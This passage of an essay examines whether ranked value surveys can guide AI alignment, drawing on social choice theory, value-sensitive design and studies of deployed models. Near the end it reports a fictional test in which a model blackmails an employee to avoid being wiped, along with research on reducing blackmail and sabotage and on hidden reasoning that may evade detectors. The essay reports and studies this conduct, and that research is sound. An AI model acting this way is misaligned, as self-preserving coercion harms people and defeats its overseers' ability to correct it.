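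Weights also mean little apart from the scale used to score the answers. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B beats A by 0.83 to 0.76. If the developer marks honesty more strictly, so that B gets 0.6 instead of 0.8, A wins by 0.76 to 0.69, even though the person's priorities and the two answers haven't changed. A survey that asked people directly for weights would therefore also have to show them what a given score looks like in practice.

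Adding up weighted scores assumes that more helpfulness is always worth the same, however honest the answer is. But a lie that suits someone's needs perfectly may do more harm than a clumsy one. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) sets out a formal way to calculate how well a rule of behaviour fits a value. It treats an AI system's actions as moves between states of the world, and looks at how the rule changes which moves are preferable. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that additive preferences are a simplification, and that representing and combining human values needs much more work.

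Another gap in Rokeach's survey is that respondents never rank values from one list against values from the other. The 36 values form 630 pairs, and 324 of these, more than half, have one value from each list. A person's two rankings could be merged into a single list in about nine billion ways without changing the order within either.

### A parent, a child and a teacher

Suppose next that a company is building a homework helper and asks a parent, a child and a teacher to rank three of Rokeach's instrumental values.

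| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | obedient | honest | helpful |
| Child | helpful | obedient | honest |
| Teacher | honest | helpful | obedient |

The parent and the child put obedience above honesty, the parent and the teacher put honesty above helpfulness, and the child and the teacher put helpfulness above obedience. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the group a consistent ranking, even though each person has one. Median ranks don't settle the order either, because each value is ranked first, second and third once, which gives all three a median of 2.

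If the company held a series of votes, whoever set their order could choose the winner. If the first vote is between obedience and honesty, obedience wins and then loses to helpfulness. If it is between honesty and helpfulness, honesty wins and then loses to obedience. If it is between helpfulness and obedience, helpfulness wins and then loses to honesty.

Such circles needn't be common. If every order were equally likely, three people ranking three values would produce a circle about one time in 18. Real groups often share some priorities, which can make circles rarer, but longer lists make them more likely.

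Average ranks, which researchers often report, avoid circles, but the winner can depend on which other values are on the list. Imagine that three people rank the values honest, helpful, obedient, and two rank them helpful, obedient, honest. "Helpful" comes first with an average of 1.6, ahead of "honest" at 1.8. If the researchers take "obedient" off the list, "honest" comes first with an average of 1.4, while "helpful" stays at 1.6, even though nobody has changed their mind about honesty and helpfulness. Versions of the Rokeach survey differ in a few values, so a developer who used average ranks could get a different winner just by choosing another version.

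### What Arrow's theorem adds

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't due to a badly chosen method. Suppose that at least two people rank at least three options, and that somebody wants a rule for combining their rankings into one. Arrow set out some conditions that such a rule should meet:

1. It works for any rankings that people might give.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent order, without circles.
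3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what else is on the list.
5. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails the second, and average ranks fail the fourth.

The theorem also applies within one person, with values in place of voters. Ranking the possible answers by honesty gives one order, ranking them by helpfulness gives another, and the developer wants a single order. Giving the important values more votes doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem applies no matter how many voters share the same ranking. Giving honesty absolute priority produces a consistent order only by making honesty the dictator that the fifth condition rules out.

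However, Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a fair decision is impossible. It shows that rankings alone can't provide a general procedure with all five properties, so a developer has to add information or drop a condition. The company could ask the three people how much each value matters. Suppose they answer on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Person | Obedient | Honest | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 9 | 2 |
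| Child | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Teacher | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 18 |

Now honesty wins clearly. But the total is meaningful only if a point from the child represents the same strength of feeling as a point from the parent or teacher. If the child's points should count double, helpfulness wins by 28 to 27. The company has avoided the theorem by making the substantial assumption that it can compare how strongly a child and two adults feel.

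The company could also set a minimum for each value, such as .7 for honesty and .5 for helpfulness, and accept any answer that meets both, without looking for a complete order. In the business example, B would pass and A would fail. Minimums make sense when something outside the ranking justifies them, such as a law or a moral duty not to deceive people. Without such a reason, the company still makes the trade-off when it chooses the numbers, but less openly. Several answers may pass, or none may.

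It may often be best to ask people about behaviour instead of value words. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, lists four things that stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant to the design, how important it is compared with others, how best to understand it, and what it requires in the particular case. A ranking records only the second. The parent, the child and the teacher might all accept a helper that gives a hint before it gives an answer. The parent might like it because it follows the school's rules, the teacher because it keeps the pupil's work honest, and the child because the hints help. Van de Poel uses the political philosopher John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for this kind of agreement, in which people agree on what to do but for different reasons.

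Designers can look for such agreement by listing features to include because nearly everyone wants them, and features to avoid because someone strongly opposes them. But a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants, as Van de Poel warns, and the child in this group is unlikely to be one of them.

### From "obedient" to a design requirement

Even if all three people ranked "obedient" first, the company wouldn't know what to build. In Van de Poel's account, designers first conceptualise a value, which means working out what it is. They then specify it for the product by translating it into norms for that setting, and those norms into design requirements.

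Van de Poel illustrates this with privacy in a health app. People who all rank privacy first could want different apps, depending on what they mean by it. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users can decide who sees what and later change their minds. If it means that information flows only where it is appropriate, for instance to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to establish beforehand which flows are appropriate and build those norms into the app.

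For the homework helper, "obedient" raises the question of whom it should obey.

| Whom the helper obeys | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| the child | do what the pupil asks | write the whole essay on request |
| the parent | keep to the rules of the household | let the parent set limits that the child can't change |
| the teacher | keep to the rules of the assignment | give only hints until the pupil has made an attempt |

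These requirements conflict when a child asks for a finished essay. Choosing one of the three people to obey wouldn't be enough, because the company would also have to decide which of that person's instructions the helper should follow. Suppose that on Monday a child tells it never to give her the answers, even if she begs. If she begs on Thursday and the helper obeys her, it disobeys what she said on Monday. Rokeach's explanation of "obedient" as "dutiful, respectful" doesn't settle this, since a dutiful tutor might well refuse.

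A designer can also use van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements in reverse, starting from a requirement and asking what it is for. The rule about giving hints first may turn out to serve learning more than obedience. If so, "obedient" was the wrong label, and the company should judge the rule by whether pupils learn. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions chicken housing design as one of van de Poel's examples. A builder of such housing also can't do much with "animal welfare" until someone has specified what a bird needs.

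A requirement is adequate only if meeting it serves the value. For example, a developer might measure obedience by the share of commands the helper carries out. The helper would then score well if it wrote every essay it was told to write, and badly if it kept to the teacher's rules. The measure is precise, but it covers only one of the meanings of obedience in the table.

Because a value can be specified in several ways, designers can sometimes remove a conflict between two values by specifying one of them differently. Refrigerator makers did this in the 1990s, when they had to replace coolants that damaged the ozone layer. They first took safety to mean a coolant that doesn't burn, which ruled out some of the options that were best for the climate. Later, German manufacturers took it to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, and found that they could use flammable coolants.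 Anyone who had asked the public to rank safety against the environment would have been asking about a conflict that better engineering could avoid. The danger of this method is that a designer can also remove a conflict by quietly weakening one of the values.

Researchers who apply value words to AI often have to work out what the words mean in a particular setting. According to *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), respect might mean appropriate language or privacy for a household assistant, while a self-driving car's values might include the safety of passengers and people outside the car. The paper describes a system built to help people refine vague definitions of a value while it learns a reward model for them.

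The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models learn underlying values or only surface preferences, redefines existing values for AI agents. It omits gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant should do and trial examples had turned out badly. It includes only those of Schwartz's values that he calls social, which concern how other people should behave. This partly addresses the mismatch between values for oneself and values for a machine, but it leaves some values out. Several of Rokeach's values, such as "clean" and "salvation", would probably be at least as hard to apply to an assistant as gratitude.

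### Whether a high rank gives a value authority

Even if a developer knew exactly what people value and how they would trade one value against another, it wouldn't follow that the system should act accordingly. Students at Michigan State ranked equality low, and Rokeach himself tried to raise its rank. A system that screens tenants should not give equality less weight because of the students' ranking.

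Van de Poel argues that something isn't valuable just because people find it important. For example, some people find it important to discriminate by race or gender. For the purposes of design, values are what people have reason to value, so designers can't take what stakeholders say "at face value". They also can't just substitute their own opinions. Van de Poel recommends that people examine the stated values together and stay open to moral values that no stakeholder has mentioned.

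Letting a deliberation override the ranking could give too much power to whoever runs the discussion. Organisers can steer a deliberation to the conclusion they want, whereas a ranking has a definite result that the developer didn't choose. This is a good reason to publish both the ranking and the arguments for departing from it. But the developer still influences the ranking by choosing the list, the respondents and the formula, so this risk doesn't justify always following it.

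"Aligned with human values" can mean several different things. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), separates instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A child who types "do my homework" shows how these can come apart:

- The instruction is to write the answers.
- The intention may be to finish before dinner.
- The child's preference, given the choice, might be to play football.
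- It is in the child's interest to learn how fractions work.
- Among the values at stake is fairness to classmates who did the work themselves.

Gabriel points out that AI researchers broadly agree a system shouldn't follow instructions extremely literally. But acting on what people intend may not be enough either, since a system also has to make sound decisions when nobody has given it instructions or formed a clear intention. A ranking of general values could help there because it doesn't depend on a particular request. But it shows which values respondents want to live by, which differs from all five items in the child's case.

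Gabriel also distinguishes minimalist from maximalist alignment. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist aim is to tie it to the correct or best scheme. Rokeach's list is a more credible candidate for the minimalist aim, since nearly everyone approves of its values. But that aim depends mainly on ruling out harm, which is not on the list, and very little on how people rank values such as "polite" and "cheerful".

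### Preferences and richer accounts of values

Developers who train a reward model on people's choices face a related objection. Li (2026) explains that approaches to alignment tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values, so that a system aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. Philosophers increasingly doubt this. A pupil may choose the shorter of two explanations because it is clearer or because a match is about to start, and the choice looks the same in the data either way.

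In this respect Rokeach's survey has an advantage, because respondents state their values directly rather than having them inferred from choices. But to set weights from the answers, the company still has to look at choices, since people reveal what they would give up when they face actual options. So it needs both kinds of evidence, and a way to tell which to trust when they disagree.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor and treats values as criteria that people use when they choose. Preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options, and goals are often only strategies for pursuing a value. One-word values such as "freedom" or "authenticity" leave too much open. Instead of "autonomy", for example, a criterion might be whether the assistant can find actions that would strengthen this person's autonomy.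 A reviewer can check an answer against such a criterion, as with the criteria in CoVal. Some choice theorists have also shown how to calculate preferences from a set of such criteria, which would connect the criteria to the mathematics of training.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the idea beyond AI systems and calls for "thick models of value" that could also guide institutions. This makes sense for a homework helper, because the school's marking rules affect how pupils use it at least as much as the company's design does. If a teacher grades only the final answer, pupils will prefer a helper that just gives the answer to one that insists on hints.

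However, the more detailed a description of one person's values is, the harder it is to combine with everyone else's. Thousands of people can rank the word "helpful", and a researcher can easily compare their answers, but far fewer will give the same account of what helping someone well involves. Rankings of Rokeach's words are easy to combine partly because they don't show these disagreements.

### Children's wishes and children's interests

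The gap between what people want and what a system should do is wider for children. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, children in the Maryland sessions asked for machines that would cheat on maths quizzes, which could reduce their maths anxiety. The children were also playfully testing the limits of privacy and ethics, so not every request was a serious demand.

A developer who only carried out the wish would build a system that helps the child cheat, while one who looked only at the child's interests would build a maths tutor and might ignore the anxiety. The child's reason for the wish is more useful than either approach because it shows what the problem is, even if the wish shouldn't decide the solution. If quizzes frighten a child, the system could offer practice without marks, or suggest telling the teacher.

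The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration. It also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. These provisions rule out simply doing whatever the child says or asking only the parents, but they don't provide a formula for weighing the child's interests against the child's views.

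The weight given to a wish should also depend on what is at stake. A child can decide what a homework helper is called, how it talks and which examples it uses, because a poor choice does little harm and is easy to change. A wish to read classmates' minds affects people who haven't agreed to it, so the child's enthusiasm isn't enough reason to grant it. Cases between these two are harder. For example, a 13-year-old may not want her parents to see her conversations with an assistant, but she has an interest in both privacy and protection.

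Adults can also misuse appeals to a child's interests. A parent may sincerely describe constant monitoring as good for the child when it mainly relieves the parent's own worry. A reasonable safeguard is to require anyone who overrides a child's wish to name the interest that justifies doing so and to look for a design that also respects the reason behind the wish. A ranking doesn't record the reasons behind a child's wishes, so knowing that a child put "independent" first would not help the company much to decide about monitoring.

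### Whether an AI system can have values built into it

The proposal also assumes that designers can build a listed value into a machine. Van de Poel thinks they can, because the effects of a technology depend on its design as well as on how people use it. Designers can embed a value by making a product that promotes it when people use the product as planned, or that makes certain actions possible. On a common version of this view, a product embodies a value if its designers intended it to and proper use promotes the value because of their design. A dike embodies safety from floods. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its maker intended it to, because using it doesn't promote well-being.

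Other philosophers deny that an artefact can contain values. They argue that a value is a social idea that people interpret and dispute, while a program is a set of instructions for a computer. In their view, people attribute values to an AI system because of what happens when it operates among people. For example, an algorithm placed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering that was meant to be neutral between men and women, but fewer women than men saw it. The algorithm auctioned advertising space, and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. The bias came from the combination of the code, the prices and the market, so an inspector would not have found a preference for men in the code.

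Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, takes a third position. He agrees that artefacts embody values but objects to tying those values to the designers' intentions, because they would then be hard to know and unable to change. On his account, an artefact embodies values through its affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. Affordances depend on both the artefact and things outside it. The same homework helper might encourage learning in a class where pupils explain their work aloud, and copying in one where they only hand in answers.

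The disagreement affects what a company can honestly claim. Suppose it gives "honest" a weight in the training objective and advertises an honest assistant. On the first view, the claim also requires that proper use of the assistant promotes honesty. The critics would say that the company can't make the claim about the software alone. Klenk would ask what the assistant makes people more likely to do. On all of these accounts, the weight in the objective isn't enough to establish that the assistant is honest, so the company would have to study the system in use.

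Such a study would have to continue after release, because both values and systems change. Van de Poel lists five kinds of value change: a new value can emerge, an existing one can become relevant to a technology, the relative importance of values can shift, people can come to understand a value differently, and what a value requires can change. A company that repeated Rokeach's survey every year would directly measure only shifts in relative importance. If its users began to worry about AI's electricity use, no item in the survey would clearly reflect that concern.

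### What a ranking can still do

A defender of the survey can accept nearly all of this and reply that a ranking can still set an agenda, even if it can't fully specify an objective. If a group of users puts "honest" and "helpful" at the top, a company has a reason to start with cases in which the two conflict, write requirements for those, and leave "clean" for later. Because the ranking only determines what people discuss first, mistakes in it are fairly easy to correct.

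Besides breaking ties, a ranking can settle some cases where each answer is better on a different value. Suppose honesty ranks above helpfulness, and answer C scores .9 on honesty and .5 on helpfulness, while answer D scores .6 and .7. C wins under any weights that follow the ranking, even though D is more helpful. A developer can check this by adding up the scores in ranked order. C leads by .9 to .6 after the first value and by 1.4 to 1.3 after the second. For a list of any length, an answer that leads at every step wins under any weights that follow the ranking. In the earlier example, A leads after honesty but B leads after both values, so the result depends on the exact weights. A developer can use this test to find which cases the ranking settles and which need more information from people.

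An order without weights is useful here, though the developer still needs scores that people accept and a single ranking to apply. This use is safest when little depends on the outcome, such as when choosing between two acceptable ways to word a reply. An agenda's order matters more than it may seem, because a team with limited time may never reach the later items.

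## Evidence from trained and deployed AI models

Developers already put words such as "helpful" and "honest" into the principles they train models on, so researchers can study how these words work in practice. Some have looked for values in a deployed model's conversations. Others have written requests in which two values conflict, or trained models to give less weight to one value.

None of the studies in this section used the Rokeach Value Survey. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) lists it among the available questionnaires, but the study it describes tested models with two others. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models, the theory of values that researchers use most often in these tests is Schwartz's.

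### Values in Claude's conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a subjective judgement, such as whether someone should change careers. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and name each value in Claude's replies in one to four words. The values could be implicit. If a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

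The model produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. Software grouped similar labels, and the researchers edited the results into five broad categories. They didn't assign Rokeach's values to these categories, so the last column of the table shows only one plausible way to do it.

| Category | Share of labels | What it covers | Rokeach values that might belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | quality, efficiency, use of resources | capable, ambitious |
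| Epistemic | 22.2% | knowledge, logic, precision | logical, intellectual, wisdom |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, respect | equality, polite, true friendship |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, ethical treatment, preventing harm | family security, national security |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, self-expression, wellbeing | self-respect, inner harmony, imaginative |

Huang and colleagues write that all of Rokeach's values seem to have an equivalent among Claude's. With 3,307 labels for Claude's values to choose from, it would be surprising if "polite" or "equality" had none. The matches can also be loose. For example, the researchers match Schwartz's "stimulation" partly with playfulness and humour. They don't report how many of Claude's labels have an equivalent on Rokeach's list, which would matter more to a developer who wanted to use the list.

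The fit seems worse in that direction. More than half of the labels are practical or epistemic, and Rokeach's survey includes only a handful of such values. Among Claude's ten most frequent values, only "helpfulness" has nearly the same name as one of Rokeach's. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, followed by professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

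Claude's values also varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education.

The percentages measure how often a label came up, not how Claude ranks its values. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3% of conversations, so it was presumably trying to help in most of the others, yet fewer than a quarter have the label "helpfulness". The 3% may be more informative about Claude's priorities, because users in those conversations typically wanted harmful or unethical content, and Claude gave up some helpfulness for values such as "harm prevention".

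It is also unclear whose values some of the labels describe. If Claude writes a prayer because a user asked for one, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but that doesn't mean Claude is devout. In about a fifth of the conversations where Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value the user did. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate or whether Claude was just telling people what they wanted to hear.

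### Automated detection in place of hand coding

If software can find values in text, it might replace the two researchers who coded the Maryland children's designs by hand. How accurate it appears depends a good deal on how it is checked. In the Claude study, six reviewers looked at the labels for 80 conversations and accepted them 98.8% of the time. They had to consider which values they would have named and whether the model's labels covered these, which is an easier test to pass than an exact match. The study didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

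De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025), in *Value Lens*, used a stricter test. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads papers on a theory of values and describes each value, and an expert corrects the descriptions.
2. A language model uses the descriptions to list the values in a text.
3. A further check by a language model estimates how strongly the text supports or opposes each value.

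The researchers took 7,600 short texts from a dataset labelled with Schwartz's 19 narrower values, removed the labels and had Value Lens assign new ones. Only 25% of its labels matched the originals (its precision), and it found 48% of the original labels (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was .33, where 1 is perfect. The best of the six rival systems scored .39. The researchers report no check of the third step.

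Value Lens's accuracy also differed between values. It scored .69 for care for nature and .53 for following rules, but only .14 for avoiding upsetting other people and .10 for personal security. It would therefore probably detect the Rokeach value "obedient" more reliably than "polite" or "family security".

Value Lens doesn't need training on labelled texts, so a researcher could give it Rokeach's definitions instead of Schwartz's. But de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues tested it only on written texts and Schwartz's values, not on storyboards or children's speech. If its precision were the same on those, human coders would not have chosen three out of four of the labels it gave to a child's robot. A newer language model might do better, but someone would have to code a sample by hand to find out.

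People's approval of an AI is a poor substitute for checking its estimates of their values against their own answers. Yun and colleagues had an AI estimate 20 people's Schwartz value scores from a month of their chats. The estimates matched the people's own answers only moderately, and tended to be too high for self-direction and too low for tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

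### Requests that set two values against each other

In ordinary conversations, a model can often satisfy several values at once. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when it can't. The researchers picked random pairs from the 3,307 value labels in the Claude study and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict, including versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one example, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

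Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

These figures don't show how often real users run into such conflicts, because the researchers designed the requests to cause them. Models from different companies follow different principles, so their disagreements don't prove that any one set of principles is unclear. The results for five OpenAI models are better evidence of unclear principles, since OpenAI trains them all to follow its Model Spec. Three AI judges checked the models' replies against this document. In the table, a reply fails if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

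| 1,000 requests sampled from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| all requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| those on which the 12 models disagreed strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different replies, at least one of them is likely to break a rule. The last column, which covers cases where all five failed, is better evidence of a problem with the Spec, because at least one of such varied replies would probably comply if the Spec allowed a good answer. In some of these cases, Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradict each other. Under the Spec, for instance, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid providing dangerous information. Whatever a model does with a request that has both legitimate and harmful uses, it may violate one of these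 principles. Still, all five models failed on only about one in 20 of even the most contested requests.

The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the replies, and overall agreement was moderate (kappa .42). In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote it. One judge found the reply acceptable because it contained nothing false, while another objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Like this one, most of the disagreements were about what a principle requires, and a ranking wouldn't settle them.

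Replies can follow the principles and still differ in quality. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the judges considered all the replies compliant.

Models and judges interpret the Model Spec differently even though it includes detailed rules and examples. They would presumably have even more freedom to interpret a list of 36 values with only a few words of explanation for each, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a list.

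A model also isn't neutral when its developer leaves a conflict between values unresolved. On the requests with the most disagreement between models, Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", and OpenAI's more often expressed "efficiency and resource optimization". Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could come from the models' training data as well as from the companies' written principles.

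### Training and prompting models towards a value profile

Rokeach changed students' rankings of values and then checked whether their behaviour changed. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, did something similar with three small open models. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate version of each model to give every statement about that value the lowest rating and keep its other ratings the same.

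They tested these versions on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In one post, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The table shows how far the models' verdicts moved in the expected direction. The figures are weighted changes in probability, not the percentage of verdicts that changed, and a negative figure means the verdicts moved in the opposite direction.

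| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Training a model only to give different ratings on a questionnaire can change how it judges people's disputes. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to shape a model with a values survey. But the effect varied greatly between models and values. The models learned to rate conformity lower, for example, but this didn't change their verdicts.

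That failure is relevant to Rokeach's list because "obedient", "polite" and "self-controlled" are close to what Schwartz means by conformity. Nie and colleagues found that descriptions of actions carried over more reliably than descriptions of restraint or deference. A developer training obedience this way might do better with statements about what an obedient assistant does than with Rokeach's definition, "dutiful, respectful".

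An AI model produced the expected verdicts, though two people who checked 290 of them mostly found them reasonable. The experiment also only lowered one value at a time, so it doesn't show whether training could raise a value, let alone teach a model to rank 18 of them.

Developers can also describe the values in a prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with a request. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), the researchers asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, which they explained as caring about status, prestige and control over people and resources. They took these explanations from Schwartz's work rather than only naming the value.

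Measuring the effect of a prompt is difficult. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic detector to judge whether replies expressed the intended value, so any errors it makes affect the result. Models may also struggle to express a value on demand. According to *GYROval* (2026), which compares tests of models' values, *Value Portrait* (2025) first had GPT-4o write replies aimed at particular values. This worked only about 11% of the time, so *Value Portrait* had it write replies without a target instead.

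*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) derived profiles of users from Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and found that giving a model only the values relevant to a question worked better than giving it the whole profile. Both the profile and the selection of values are easy to change for another user. Training a model on examples labelled with Schwartz's values instead fixes its profile, as *Model vs. User* (2026) points out. A developer with a user's full Rokeach ranking would still need a way to decide which few of the 36 values matter for each question.

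### Whether models act on the values they state

Many researchers have measured models' values by asking them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. *Value Portrait* asked 44 models to judge how closely replies to everyday questions matched their own thoughts, and most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction.

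A model's answers to a values survey may mainly show that it has learned what people approve of. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable traits. Theories of human values assume that values are stable across situations, and the review also questions whether this is true of models. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chiu and others in which the values that models preferred in dilemmas could predict risky behaviour.

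A model can also identify an action as wrong and take it anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which an AI system whose main goal is to serve American interests learns that a company is about to wipe it, and that the employee responsible is having an affair. The model wrote in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but decided to do it because it couldn't serve American interests if it no longer existed. A questionnaire about honesty or respect for privacy might not have predicted this, since the model could apparently identify what people would object to.

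### Explained principles and advice about dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for training that would prevent behaviour such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. When their main tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 the opportunity to do one of these things, it did so in 22% of cases on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a very similar situation behaves well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

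To get the better examples, the researchers temporarily added a paragraph to the model's instructions, collected its replies and removed the paragraph before training. Some paragraphs described a single value, such as honesty or transparency. The best one combined several values and explained how to act on them. For example, the AI should argue openly for changing an unjust rule but leave the final decision to humans. This gives a model much more guidance than a ranking of "obedient" and "independent" could, because it specifies how the model should be independent and within what limits.

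Another set of examples worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much material, even though it resembled the tests much less. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. One user, responsible for a power grid's security, asked how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude explained what to consider and who should take part in the decision, but declined to pick a number.

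The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader automated audit of its behaviour than models trained on cases like the tests. That matters more than the test scores, because a developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

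Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model the right behaviour often isn't enough, and that teaching it the reasons helps. Their experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the examples' general quality. In the advice dataset, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, and the rate was 19% without that step. The rewriting may have improved more than the answers' reasoning.

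The results show that language about values can change what a model does, including in situations unlike its training. But the researchers used explanations, stories and thousands of worked examples, not a ranked list of single words, so the results aren't evidence that Rokeach's survey would have a similar effect.

### How far character training carries over

The effects of even good training may depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

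Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, reporting that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because Kutasov and colleagues compared particular methods, mostly on older models, and some of those methods also generalised poorly to new contexts. A developer who trains a homework helper to be honest with pupils therefore can't assume that it will be honest in a report to their teacher.

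The developer would have to test the helper in both situations to find out, and reading its explanations may not be enough. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A detector that finds "honesty" throughout such a model's text could therefore miss the considerations behind its actions.
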